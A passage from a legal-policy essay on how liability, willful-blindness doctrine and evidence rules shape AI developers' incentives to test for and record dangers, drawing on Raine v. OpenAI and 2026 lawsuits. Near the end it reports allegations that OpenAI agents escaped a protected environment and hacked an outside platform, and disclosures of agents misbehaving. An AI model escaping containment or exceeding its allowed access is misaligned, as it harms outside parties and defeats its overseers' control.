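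Ramakrishnan has become more favorable to this approach. In a 2024 newspaper article, he suggested that direct regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities hadn't yet emerged. He now thinks they are emerging and that the law must require frontier developers to investigate and reduce the risks they create. Independent firms or officials would have the power to check, before anybody was hurt, that developers were doing this competently. The possible requirements range from disclosing how a company tests its models to supervision as intensive as that of nuclear power.

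Superficial testing can persist under regulation, because an inspector can also accept a bad test. And companies are often well placed to influence the rules. Wagner argued in 1997 that manufacturers with a lot at stake are likely to organize more effectively than members of the public, each of whom faces only a small risk.

Wagner (2004), in *Commons Ignorance*, adds that regulation can itself discourage companies from learning about harm. She found that American environmental laws often failed to require basic information about pollution and hazardous products. Companies that volunteered bad news were more likely to face fines and new restrictions than to be rewarded. Some reporting duties also depended on what the company believed. For example, a company had to report an accidental release of a hazardous substance only if it believed the amount exceeded a daily limit, so a company that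 didn't measure carefully might have nothing to report.

An AI regulator could easily repeat this mistake. Suppose it delays the release of a chatbot whose developer reports dangerous doses in 2% of answers, but approves a competitor's chatbot based on a weaker test. Both developers will learn to prefer the weaker test. The regulator should therefore set the method before anybody knows the results, apply it to both chatbots, and punish a missing or inadequate test more severely than an honest bad result. It would still have to block the release of a chatbot that was too dangerous, so some bad results would still hurt the developer.

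Regulation also leaves the ordinary liability rules in place unless the legislature changes them. A developer that must run a dosage test every six months will run it, but may not investigate an unexpected pattern in the results if that would mainly produce evidence for claimants.

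## When deliberate ignorance counts as knowledge

A developer that notices a worrying pattern in its test results and decides not to investigate may be willfully blind, and courts often treat willful blindness as knowledge. If they always did, a developer would gain little by canceling a test whose result it feared. But judges created the doctrine mainly to convict people such as smugglers, and it covers fewer developers than one might expect.

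### From smugglers to deep fryers

In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), prosecutors charged a man over marijuana hidden in a car he was driving. He said he hadn't known it was there. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld his conviction on the ground that deliberate ignorance could count as knowledge. The court required "a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth" (quoted in Alexander Sarch, *Excerpt from Criminally Ignorant*, 2019). Its current model jury instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, is based on *Jewell*. Jurors may find knowledge if the defendant was aware of a high probability that the car contained drugs and deliberately avoided learning the truth, but not if he actually believed there were no drugs or was simply careless or foolish.

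Section 2.02(7) of the *Model Penal Code*, a model statute that the American Law Institute published in 1962, doesn't require deliberate avoidance. It says a person knows a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it exists, "unless he actually believes that it does not exist". Sarch thinks this covers both too much and too little. Under this test, a courier who sees a 60% chance of drugs in a suitcase and has no way of checking counts as knowing, although he avoided nothing, while a courier who sees a 35% chance and refuses to look inside doesn't count.

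States differ in how closely they follow the model text. The Delaware Code's *Knowledge of high probability* (2025) copies it almost word for word. Missouri based its criminal code on the same model but defined knowledge as actual awareness. In *State v. Nations*, which Open Casebook reproduces, a Missouri court read that definition as excluding people who deliberately avoid learning a fact.

The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in a civil case, *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011, published by FindLaw). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, wanted to supply an American retailer with deep fryers. It bought a fryer made by the French company SEB and copied everything except the cosmetic features. The model it chose was sold in Hong Kong and had no US patent markings. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check for patents but didn't tell him it had copied the design, and he missed SEB's patent. SEB sued Pentalpha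 for encouraging other companies to infringe the patent, a claim that requires knowledge.

The Court held that willful blindness was enough, provided the defendant subjectively believes that a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The lower court had asked only whether Pentalpha showed "deliberate indifference" to a "known risk". The Supreme Court rejected that test as too easy to satisfy, but thought the evidence met the stricter one. It could see no reason for keeping the lawyer uninformed except to be able to claim ignorance later.

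Willful blindness is a more serious fault than negligence or recklessness. The painkiller chatbot's developer is negligent if it should have realized that the chatbot might give dangerous doses but didn't. It is reckless if it realizes there is a substantial risk and releases the chatbot anyway. It is willfully blind if it believes the chatbot very probably gives dangerous answers and acts to avoid finding them.

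Simons (2022) complains in *The Willful Blindness Doctrine* that courts rarely define "highly probable", but he is nearly certain that the drafters of the *Model Penal Code* meant more than 50%. In the worked example, the chatbot had a 10% chance of being dangerous, so a developer that skipped the test wouldn't be willfully blind. Yet the $1m test catches 80% of dangers, and each one it catches saves society $80m after the cost of the fix, so the test is worth running whenever the chance of danger exceeds about 1.6%. The doctrine therefore does nothing about a wide range of risks that somebody ought to investigate.

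The answer also depends on how specifically a court describes the fact. A company with a hundred million users can be nearly certain that its chatbot will give somebody a dangerous answer, while thinking it unlikely that the chatbot quadruples painkiller doses. If the general belief were enough, every large developer would meet the first requirement, so courts will probably look for a more specific belief. In *Global-Tech*, the question was whether Pentalpha believed that this particular fryer was patented. Believing that patents on kitchen appliances are common wouldn't have been enough.

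### Where the doctrine matters in a civil case

A claimant suing for negligence usually doesn't need to prove willful blindness. The man with the damaged liver can rely on constructive knowledge and the duty to test, so he doesn't have to show what anyone at the company believed. Proving willful blindness would be harder and wouldn't increase his compensation.

The doctrine matters when a claim requires knowledge. For example, the victims of a phishing campaign might accuse a developer of knowingly helping the criminals who used its model. A burden-shifting rule triggered by knowledge raises the same issue, because a court must decide whether a developer that canceled a test "knew" what the test would have shown. A legislature that wants canceling the test to count as knowledge should write that into the statute. Otherwise a court might follow the Missouri decision, or Justice Anthony Kennedy,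 who argued in his *Global-Tech* dissent that judges shouldn't expand a knowledge requirement by analogy.

Many courts award punitive damages for consciously disregarding a serious danger, which is close to recklessness. Sarch points out that someone who acts in willful ignorance is always at least reckless, because he suspects the truth and goes ahead. A claimant in such a court could rely on the suspicion alone, although evidence of a canceled test would probably increase the award. The doctrine that willful ignorance counts as knowledge is more likely to decide the outcome where punitive damages require actual knowledge.

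A finding of willful blindness also doesn't help the claimant prove causation, which is their biggest problem, because it concerns only the company's state of mind. In the terms Wagner used for chemicals, willful blindness extends the "Penalty for Knowledge" to some companies that avoided knowledge, but leaves the "Immunity for Ignorance" in place.

### When each employee knows a part

A company has no mind of its own, so courts attribute its employees' knowledge to it. In *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, Diamantis (2019) explains that most federal appeals courts require that a single employee knew everything necessary. He illustrates the problem with someone who receives $1.61, $2.37 and $0.96. She has all the information needed to work out whether that makes five dollars, but doesn't know the answer until she adds the amounts and gets $4.94. In a large company, different people may hold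 the three amounts.

At the chatbot developer, a support worker might have received a complaint about an overdose, and an engineer might have noticed odd answers about medicines. A product manager knows that the next version is for people with chronic pain. Anyone with all this information would be alarmed, but each of them may see no danger in the part they know. Under the usual rule, the company doesn't know about the danger. It probably isn't willfully blind either, because nobody has the suspicion that willful blindness requires.

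A few courts have instead added together what different employees knew. Diamantis argues that requiring one fully informed employee lets a company spread information so thinly that no employee is ever fully informed, while adding everything up risks treating all information in the company as knowledge. He proposes a sliding test that considers how much effort managing the information would have taken and how well comparable companies would have managed it. He developed the test for criminal law but thinks it would need only modest changes for civil cases.

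Sarch would also attribute knowledge to a company when some employees culpably keep others ignorant. A manager who forbids support workers to forward medical complaints to the safety team could qualify, even if the safety team suspects nothing. The people who arrange such barriers may also face personal consequences. According to Hill and Shapira (2026), the oversight duty that directors and officers owe under corporate law now makes them accountable for how they shape the flow of information. But that duty protects the company and its shareholders, so enforcing it wouldn't compensate the man with the damaged liver.

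### Four developers

Four versions of the chatbot developer show how much turns on what somebody suspected and when. The verdicts below apply the *Global-Tech* test.

| What the developer did | Believed a danger was highly probable? | Deliberately avoided learning more? | Willfully blind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never thought of the risk | No | No | No |
| Canceled a test after a warning from staff | Yes, if the warning was specific and credible | Yes | Probably |
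| Stopped keeping logs | Depends on what it had already heard | Yes, unless it had another reason | Arguable |
| Kept logs that nobody read | Usually not | Arguable | Probably not |

#### The risk nobody thought of

A company isn't willfully blind if it never occurred to anyone there that people would ask a chatbot about painkillers, though the oversight may be careless, even inexcusable. Sarch discusses a host who dislikes a guest with a seafood allergy and, perhaps for that reason, never thinks to check the salad dressing. Some philosophers would call this willful ignorance, but criminal law wouldn't, because the host has no suspicion to avoid confirming.

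The same problem arises when someone gives an AI agent a broad instruction. In an example from *Operational Agency*, a user asks for a report on market trends, and the agent creates other agents that copy large amounts of protected material. The instruction alone is not evidence that the user knew about the copying or was willfully blind to it.

#### The canceled test

Suppose a safety researcher tells an executive that the chatbot recommended four times the safe dose in several trial conversations, and asks for $1m to test it properly. The executive refuses and tells the team not to raise the subject again. This case closely resembles Sarch's example of a car company's chief executive who suspects that middle managers are faking emissions tests. His advisers offer to investigate, but he tells them to spend the money on the new headquarters and never to mention the subject again. Sarch thinks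 the chief executive's ignorance would be no defense to a charge of aiding the fraud.

The case becomes harder if the executive cancels the test because it would delay the launch. Sarch notes that most courts take "deliberately" to mean acting for the purpose of staying ignorant. Some suggest that knowing one's choice will preserve one's ignorance is enough. The executive would be willfully blind on the second reading but perhaps not on the first.

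She might also argue that delay would hurt patients who need medical advice. Simons repeats Sarch's example of a drug manufacturer that skips a study of a risk to a few patients because waiting would deprive many others of an effective treatment. Even if that decision is wrong, it may be close enough to right to make the manufacturer less blameworthy than one that knew about the harm. AI developers could make this argument about almost any useful product, so a court should ask whether anyone at the company weighed the benefits when it canceled the test, or only after it was sued.

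#### The logs that stopped

Turning off logging is a deliberate act, which makes the second requirement easier to satisfy. Simons gives destroying documents and telling someone not to inquire as typical examples. He also cites a Minnesota law on environmental crimes under which taking affirmative steps to shield oneself from relevant information can itself establish knowledge. This law would be a useful model for an AI statute.

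The timing matters most. If the developer stops logging medical conversations a week after a hospital reports three overdoses, a jury could easily infer that it suspected a problem and wanted to avoid confirming it. If it never logged them because it had promised users privacy, it probably had nothing specific to suspect. Stopping after a first vague complaint falls between these cases. If a lawsuit was already foreseeable, the claimant might do better to seek an adverse inference, which doesn't depend on what the developer suspected beforehand.

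#### The logs nobody read

A developer might keep all of its chatbot's conversations but never search them for signs of harm. It would have hidden nothing, and a claimant could still find the evidence, but the employees who could fix the chatbot would learn nothing from them.

Courts disagree about whether failing to ask is enough. *Global-Tech* seems to require active efforts to avoid learning the truth. According to Simons, the Seventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, has also accepted "psychological avoidance", which means deciding to suppress one's curiosity. But it doesn't want to punish people who just lack curiosity. The Ninth Circuit (2016) let a jury find deliberate ignorance in a man who asked no questions when strangers offered him $200 to unload unidentified cargo on a deserted beach at midnight. That decision isn't binding precedent, and few software companies encounter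 anything so suspicious. But an engineer who has read the hospital's letter and could search the logs in five minutes is in a somewhat similar position.

Without such a letter, the developer is probably safe from a finding of willful blindness. Sarch (2017), in *Beyond Willful Ignorance*, argues that criminal law lacks adequate tools against professionals who recklessly remain ignorant, and proposes a new principle for those who do so repeatedly. Diamantis's test might also cover the unread logs. A developer can hardly say that reading them takes too much effort if one of its own models can scan millions of conversations, especially if its competitors already do this.

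### Is avoiding knowledge as bad as having it?

The traditional justification for the doctrine is that willfully ignorant people are as blameworthy as those who know. Sarch tests this by imagining two people who commit the same act in the same circumstances, one knowing the crucial fact and the other willfully ignorant of it. The circumstances must match because some people who knowingly commit a crime aren't very blameworthy. For example, a slightly careless accountant might be only as blameworthy as a secretary whose boss bullies her into knowingly helping with a fraud. If being as blameworthy as the secretary were enough, the accountant would count as knowing too.

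Sarch thinks willfully ignorant people are as blameworthy as those who know in some cases, but not all. In *Sarch, Alexander. Criminally Ignorant*, a review of his book, Ferzan writes that he reaches this result by adding a culpable failure to inquire to the recklessness of going ahead. She and Larry Alexander have argued elsewhere that the willfully ignorant person is simply reckless. According to Simons, Douglas Husak and Craig Callender would punish such people less than those who know. Deborah Hellman points out that some people have good reasons to remain ignorant, such as a defense lawyer whose professional duty is not to investigate doubts about a client's testimony. Kennedy used a similar example in his dissent and thought legislators should settle the moral question.

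Simons accepts the doctrine in principle but wants courts to narrow it, or preferably stop using it until research shows that juries can apply it accurately and consistently. He mentions that willful blindness might be treated like knowledge because the willfully blind person would most likely have done the same thing had he known. For example, a smuggler who avoids looking in the suitcase would probably have carried the drugs even if he had looked.

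The developer in the worked example, by contrast, avoids the test because it would have to fix any danger it found. Since it would have behaved better had it known, this argument gives no reason to blame it as much as a company that knowingly released a dangerous chatbot. But a liability rule could improve the behavior of such a developer, because only its decision not to test keeps it from making the chatbot safe.

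The disagreement about blame therefore matters more for punitive damages than for compensation. A rule can reasonably make a developer compensate people for harm it avoided discovering, even if the developer doesn't deserve the same punishment as one that knew. Kennedy similarly argued that patent law doesn't aim to punish people according to their blame. The majority replied that encouraging invention doesn't require protecting companies that deliberately avoid learning about patents.

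### Avoiding the first warning

Because the doctrine requires suspicion, a developer can escape it by making sure nobody becomes suspicious. It might skip exploratory tests or discourage staff from writing down their worries, much as some patent lawyers advise engineers not to read other companies' patents. A well-advised developer would do this before it heard of any particular danger.

Suppose 10% of chatbots are dangerous, and a free screening test flags 15% of chatbots, including all the dangerous ones. A flagged chatbot then has a two-thirds chance of being dangerous. A developer that sees a flag can pay $1m for an investigation that settles whether the chatbot is dangerous, followed by a $20m fix if it is. That costs an expected $14.3m. If the developer doesn't investigate and courts treat it as knowing of the danger, it has a two-thirds chance of facing the $135m that the worked example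 put on launching with a known danger, or $90m on average. If the flag made no difference in court, not investigating would cost only $6.7m on average. The doctrine works well at this point because it leads the developer to investigate.

However, the developer must first decide whether to run the screen. Its expected cost is $2.15m if it runs the screen and $1.0m if it doesn't, because a developer that has never seen a flag isn't willfully blind. It therefore turns down a free test that would have reduced society's expected cost from $10m to $2.15m.

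Dong (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Legal Contexts*, finds a similar pattern in a mathematical model. Incentives, not morals, keep everyone in the model from offending knowingly. Penalties need to influence whether people inquire, but the doctrine affects that decision only for those who already have a strong suspicion.

The doctrine is still useful when a developer receives warnings it didn't seek. A developer can't stop a hospital from writing to it, and would struggle to stop every employee from noticing an alarming answer. The doctrine makes ignoring such warnings risky, but gives the developer no reason to make them more likely.

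### Presuming knowledge when monitoring is missing

A legislature could deal with the missing first warning by requiring certain monitoring and having courts presume that a developer who skipped it knew what it would have shown. The developer could rebut the presumption by proving that the monitoring would have revealed nothing relevant. The claimant wouldn't have to prove that anyone had been suspicious or had deliberately avoided the truth.

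In the screening example, skipping the screen is cheaper for the developer only while claimants win less than 21.5% of their cases. To make screening cheaper, the presumption would have to raise their chances from 10% to above 21.5%. A presumption about knowledge alone might not raise them enough, since claimants often lose on causation, so the statute should also presume that the developer would have acted on what it learned. Once the developer has run the screen and seen a flag, the willful blindness doctrine gives it a strong reason to keep investigating, so the presumption and the doctrine work better together than either does alone.

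A monitoring duty would also help when nobody reads the logs. If the statute required developers to search their logs regularly for reports of injury, a court wouldn't have to decide whether an engineer had chosen not to look or had never thought to. This fits Sarch's theory fairly well. As Simons describes it, the theory treats ignorance as willful only if someone who suspected the truth breached a duty to inform himself before acting. A statute could establish that duty and specify what it requires, and the presumption would remove the need to prove the suspicion.

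That last step is hard to justify as punishment. Sarch doubts that negligence alone could ever make someone as blameworthy as a person who knew, and a developer might miss a required search because it is disorganized. A drafter could let presumed knowledge support compensation but require proof of actual suspicion before a jury could add punitive damages. Developers would still have an incentive to run the screen, because the 21.5% figure counts only compensation.

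## Deciding how a developer's findings may be used against it

A developer that runs the screen and investigates what it flags will sometimes find that its chatbot is dangerous. The rules of evidence and trial procedure largely determine how a claimant can later use that finding. A burden-shifting statute can change those rules or leave them alone, and either choice affects how much developers want to know.

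### What a bad result can prove

A test that found dangerous doses in 2% of the painkiller chatbot's answers would prove what the developer knew. It would also be strong evidence that the man's injury was foreseeable, and it would help him argue causation, because it would show that the model produces this kind of answer.

If the chatbot is already in use, the finding may create a duty to warn users. Many states require a seller that learns of a serious danger after the sale to warn customers if a reasonable seller would. A chatbot developer can put a warning on every user's screen within hours, so it would struggle to argue that a warning was impractical. Failing to warn could then be a breach even if releasing the chatbot wasn't.

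The finding can also support punitive damages. California, where the largest group of chatbot injury suits is pending, requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, which can include consciously disregarding other people's safety. If the defendant is a company, the claimant must also tie that state of mind to an officer, director or "managing agent". A bad result therefore creates more legal risk once an executive knows about it, which gives a company a reason to keep it from the people who could delay a launch.

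Ford's own crash tests were damaging evidence against it in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981). The tests had shown that the Pinto's fuel tank could leak when another car hit it from behind at fairly low speed, and Ford sold the car anyway. A California jury awarded $125m in punitive damages to a boy who suffered severe burns. The trial judge cut this to $3.5m, and the appeals court upheld the reduced award.

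A company can also use the same kind of record in its defense if it responded to the findings. If the chatbot's developer retrained the model, repeated the test and found almost no dangerous answers, the first result becomes part of the developer's proof that it took care.

### Both uses in *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine died in April 2025 at age 16. In their *First Amended Complaint*, his family allege that OpenAI's moderation software, which scores messages for signs of danger, flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. The family allege that OpenAI's systems never ended a conversation with him, although ChatGPT routinely refuses requests for copyrighted text.

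If that is right, OpenAI's monitoring gave it warnings that it didn't act on. But this part of the complaint names no employee who read the scores, so a court would have to decide whether a company knows what its software has recorded. The family also allege that OpenAI could have analyzed whole conversations and would have found clear warning signs. That supports constructive knowledge but does little to show what anyone actually knew. The software also had limits. By the family's account, the last image Adam uploaded should have caused alarm, but the software scored it 0% for self-harm risk.

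OpenAI's main evidence of care is its testing. In the answer that Ramakrishnan quotes, the company says it tested each model before and after release and updated it based on the results. The family had already used OpenAI's later work to attack that testing. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it published a comparison with GPT-4o, the model Adam had used. According to the complaint, GPT-4o had scored 100% on a test about self-harm instructions that apparently asked one question at a time. On a test using longer conversations, it scored 73.5%.

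The lower score depends on which conversations the testers chose, so it doesn't mean that 26.5% of ordinary conversations about self-harm went wrong. It still helps the family, who allege that the first test created an illusion of safety. If OpenAI had left GPT-4o out of the comparison, the family would have lost one of their better arguments. A developer that invents a more realistic test therefore has a legal reason not to run it on models that people have already used, though those would be the most useful ones to check.

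The family also rely on a blog post that OpenAI published on the day they sued. In it, OpenAI acknowledged that it had "learned over time" that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The family call this an admission that OpenAI knew, but accept that it may have learned of the problem only after releasing GPT-4o. When OpenAI learned of the problem matters most for punitive damages, because anything it first learned after Adam's death can't prove that it consciously disregarded a danger to him, though it might help show what better testing would have found.

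OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI added in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint quoted his chats selectively and that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal.

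Both sides are relying on the same conversations. The family found them on Adam's devices, so if OpenAI had kept no logs, the conversations would still have been in the case and OpenAI would only have had a harder time preparing its defense. For injuries like this one, a developer gains very little by not keeping transcripts, but it may gain more by not computing risk scores or running realistic tests.

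No jury will weigh this evidence soon. *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists *Raine* among the ChatGPT cases that California's courts are handling together. A judge approved the coordination of 12 suits in February 2026 (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026), and by July there were about two dozen. Swift reported that lawyers expected at least 50 and that the litigation could last years (*OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August the judge was still approving the claimants' legal team (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

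### Suits that use a company's own disclosures

In a Florida case, a woman claims that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it couldn't have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The alleged flags in *Raine* would make it difficult for OpenAI to argue there that it couldn't have known. The facts of the two cases differ, but a company that monitors more closely will find that argument harder to make.

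Other claimants rely on companies' public statements. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly for making unfounded claims that its products were safe. Bernard and Hendrix (2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*) note that the states cite the company's own admissions about an incident involving its agents and the AI platform Hugging Face. Iowa added a separate claim over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. In suits like these, evidence of a failure is damaging if it contradicts the company's advertising, whether or not the failure injured anyone. A developer can reduce that risk by making more modest safety claims while still looking just as hard for failures.

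A month later, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that hundreds of OpenAI agents escaped a protected environment in July and hacked an outside platform, and that OpenAI took days to notice. It cites news reports for several later incidents that the companies were investigating. The complaint also criticizes OpenAI's delay, so a company can be blamed in this suit both for what it found and for finding it late.

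### Findings made before and after an injury

The rules of evidence have little effect on some decisions about whether to look for failures. In the worked example, a developer that finds a danger before release fixes it for $20m, so it never faces the $135m expected cost of launching with the finding in its files. Cutting that $135m to $50m would not change its decision to look.

As the failure-to-look trigger showed, when a fix costs $80m, a heavy penalty for knowing about a failure discourages the developer from testing for it, but without the penalty the developer launches without the fix.

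After an injury the problem is different, because a fix can't help the people already hurt, but the finding can help them sue. Suppose the chatbot has caused $100m of harm and will cause another $100m unless somebody finds and fixes the fault. An investigation that is certain to find it costs $1m, and the fix costs $5m. Injured people win 10% of the time without the finding and 90% of the time with it.

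| Developer's expected cost | Doesn't investigate | Investigates, claimants can use the finding | Investigates, claimants can't use the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation and fix | $0 | $6m | $6m |
| Damages for past harm | $10m | $90m | $10m |
| Damages for future harm | $10m | $0 | $0 |
| Total | $20m | $96m | $16m |

Keeping the finding out of court makes the investigation worthwhile for the developer and prevents $100m of harm. The people already hurt can expect $10m in compensation, the same as if nobody had investigated. But some companies would have investigated anyway, to protect their customers or their reputation. In those cases, keeping the finding out of court means victims lose $80m in compensation, and it prevents no additional harm.

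A burden-shifting rule can achieve the same thing at less cost to victims. If a developer that doesn't investigate loses more than 48% of the time, on claims for both past and future harm, it's better off investigating even though claimants can use whatever it finds. If it would lose 70% of the time, not investigating costs it $140m, while investigating still costs $96m.

### Discovery and legal privilege

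Claimants obtain test results mainly through discovery, so limiting discovery would make a bad result less dangerous to the developer. It would also stop the man with the damaged liver from finding out that the developer never tested. A milder option is a protective order, which lets his lawyers and experts use sensitive documents but not publish them. This addresses a company's concern about publicity without weakening his case, although other victims may not learn that the evidence exists.

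Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers made to get legal advice. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court applied it to employees' answers during an investigation led by the company's lawyers. But the Court stressed that the underlying facts aren't privileged. A developer can withhold an engineer's memo to its lawyer about dangerous doses, but it can't refuse to say whether the chatbot gave them.

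A related rule protects material that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. After a 2019 data breach, the bank Capital One argued that this rule covered a security firm's report because the bank's lawyers had commissioned it. A federal court ordered the bank to hand over the report in 2020, finding that it would have wanted a similar one even without expecting a lawsuit. For the same reason, the results of routine testing before release would probably not be protected, even if a lawyer commissioned the tests.

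These protections may encourage some investigations after an injury, but they also encourage companies to run them badly. To keep a report confidential, lawyers may restrict who sees it, and the engineers who could fix the chatbot may get only a vague summary. The claimant loses the clearest account of what went wrong and must pay an expert to reconstruct it.

Privilege protects a developer less under a burden-shifting rule. A developer that has to prove it took care will want to show the jury its investigations, and courts generally don't let a party rely on part of a privileged investigation while hiding the rest. A statute could make this explicit by requiring a developer that relies on one test to disclose every test it ran for the same danger. That would prevent a developer from running ten tests and presenting only the best, though it might make a developer with one good result reluctant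 to run a second test.

### A privilege for self-criticism

Some companies have asked courts for a broader "self-critical analysis" privilege, which would cover honest internal reviews even if no lawyer took part. It is usually traced to *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), in which a federal court refused to let a claimant see the minutes of meetings where hospital staff had reviewed a patient's death. The judge thought doctors would stop speaking frankly if their words could be used in a malpractice suit.

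Later courts have been much less receptive to the privilege. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), the Ninth Circuit refused to protect a shipping company's routine safety reviews, reasoning that companies have good reasons to hold them even without the privilege, including to avoid lawsuits over accidents. A California appeals court rejected the privilege altogether in 1996, so OpenAI could hardly rely on it in *Raine*.

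The Ninth Circuit's reasoning is strong if victims usually win, because preventing accidents then saves money, but it is weaker if they win 10% of the time. A privilege wouldn't solve that problem, because keeping a developer's findings out of court doesn't by itself make looking for failures cheaper than not looking. Some state legislatures have created such a privilege for environmental audits. An AI version would make most sense for reviews of past incidents, and only if the developer promptly fixed the fault. Claimants should still get the raw logs and test data, or the privilege could hide evidence that nobody else can recreate.

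### Evidence of later repairs

Suppose the developer adds a dosage filter a week after the man's overdose. His lawyer would like to tell the jury that this amounts to an admission of fault. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, claimants generally can't use a later safety measure to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. They can use it for other purposes, such as showing that a filter was feasible if the developer disputes this.

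The rule that keeps a repair out of evidence removes one reason not to fix a fault. It does little harm to the plaintiff's case, since he can still call an expert to testify that a filter would have worked. But the rule does less to encourage developers to look for faults. Most federal courts apply it to the repair and not to the investigation that led to it, so the jury may hear that engineers traced the fault but not that they corrected it. A retest like the one OpenAI published with GPT-5 probably isn't protected either, because testing a model doesn't make it safer.

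Whether the rule applies also depends on who is suing. If a second user takes an overdose a month after the developer installed the filter, the filter isn't a later measure in her case, and she can use it as evidence. For a chatbot that changes every few weeks, nearly every repair comes after some injuries and before others.

*Raine* is in state court, where California's own version of the rule applies. It covers negligence, but in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) the state's Supreme Court refused to extend it to strict product liability. The court thought it unrealistic that a mass producer would risk many more lawsuits by leaving a product dangerous just to keep one repair out of evidence. That reasoning is persuasive for repairs, which prevent future claims. An investigation prevents no claims until somebody acts on it, so a drafter who wants developers to investigate more could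 extend the protection to the analysis behind a prompt repair.

### Splitting the trial

A judge can divide a trial into stages, so that jurors decide one question before they hear evidence about the next. In the mid-1980s, a federal court in Ohio tried several hundred claims over Bendectin this way. The jury heard evidence only on causation and found for the manufacturer, so it never considered the company's conduct.

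Trying causation first in the chatbot case would keep an executive's embarrassing emails from jurors while they decide whether the chatbot caused the overdose. It wouldn't exclude the 2% result, which is relevant to causation. Splitting the trial might make employees a little more willing to write down their concerns. But it also hides the conduct of a developer that never tested, and jurors' anger at that conduct is one of the few things that penalize developers for not testing. The mock juries that heard only about causation found for claimants less often as a result, which suggests that the change would hurt victims.

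A better division would keep causation and breach together and postpone punitive damages. Jurors would first hear what the developer tested and how it responded. Evidence relevant only to how much punishment it deserves would come later. California similarly lets a defendant keep evidence of its wealth from jurors until they have found that punitive damages are justified. Under a failure-to-look trigger, evidence of missing tests would have to come in the first stage, since the claimant needs it to shift the burden.

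### Whether to write it down

Lawyers often advise companies to avoid creating "bad documents". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes a 2016 guide from the legal publisher FindLaw about an engineer who notices a possible flaw and emails a supervisor. According to the guide, the email may implicate the company "when a lawsuit arises".

They argue that companies will tend to suppress records of danger unless the law requires them to keep such records, and that voluntary disclosure can be selective. They propose requiring companies to produce documents, including risk assessments, monitoring reports and incident reports. The public would see redacted versions, regulators would see everything, and courts could compare a defendant's records with those of its competitors. They surveyed six countries and the European Union in February 2025 and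 found that none allowed courts to make this comparison.

*Catastrophic Liability* argues, more optimistically, that thorough documentation lowers legal exposure for responsible developers. It relies partly on research into nuclear security by Decker and Rauhut, who consulted judges, attorneys and insurers. They found that documented good governance could significantly reduce an operator's liability and make insurance and finance easier to obtain.

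Neither side has much direct evidence about AI companies. A legal guide and the Ford case show that the fear of documents is real and has some basis, but they don't show how often it stops an engineer from reporting a fault. The nuclear research covers an industry where regulators already require extensive records, so a missing file is suspicious. That research can't establish that a developer without those requirements would gain by writing down every problem.

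*Catastrophic Liability* also gives an example that weakens its own optimistic view. It argues that courts could measure reasonable care against voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. That guidance suggests having a plan to halt development of an unacceptably risky system, and many AI companies appeared not to have one. An internal memo noting that a company had no such plan would help a claimant prove breach. Documentation therefore lowers a company's exposure if the company does what its documents recommend, but raises it otherwise.

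Engineers would do well to record the response along with the problem. The note "The chatbot gives dangerous doses" helps a claimant a lot if the file ends there, but much less if the next page describes the fix. Telling engineers to telephone instead would be worse for safety, because the people who need the information six months later wouldn't have it. It also wouldn't be much safer legally, because the company would still know about the problem and lawyers could ask a witness about the call.

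### Three recent events

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). OpenAI published these damaging findings while facing dozens of lawsuits, which is evidence against the strongest version of the theory that liability keeps companies from disclosing failures. The disclosures don't show how many incidents OpenAI missed or kept private, or whether it would have published sooner without the threat of liability. A published incident also doesn't prove that OpenAI was careless or that anyone has a valid claim. The states have used OpenAI's admissions against it, so disclosure does carry legal risk, but their suits rest mainly on other grounds and might well have been filed anyway.

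The second event is a dispute over who may discuss findings. On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. They deny this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). One said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns.

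OpenAI says it was enforcing ordinary confidentiality rules, but if the researchers are right, their colleagues may become more cautious about recording or sharing bad results. Neither account establishes that fear of liability played a part. The episode is better evidence of how much outsiders depend on a few employees for information. The Raine family already cite several former OpenAI employees who criticized its safety work, and a rule that protects documents but not the people who write them would leave an important source of information unprotected.

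Also in October, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). A subpoena demands evidence, so it doesn't show that either company broke the law. Injured people don't automatically receive what the agency collects.

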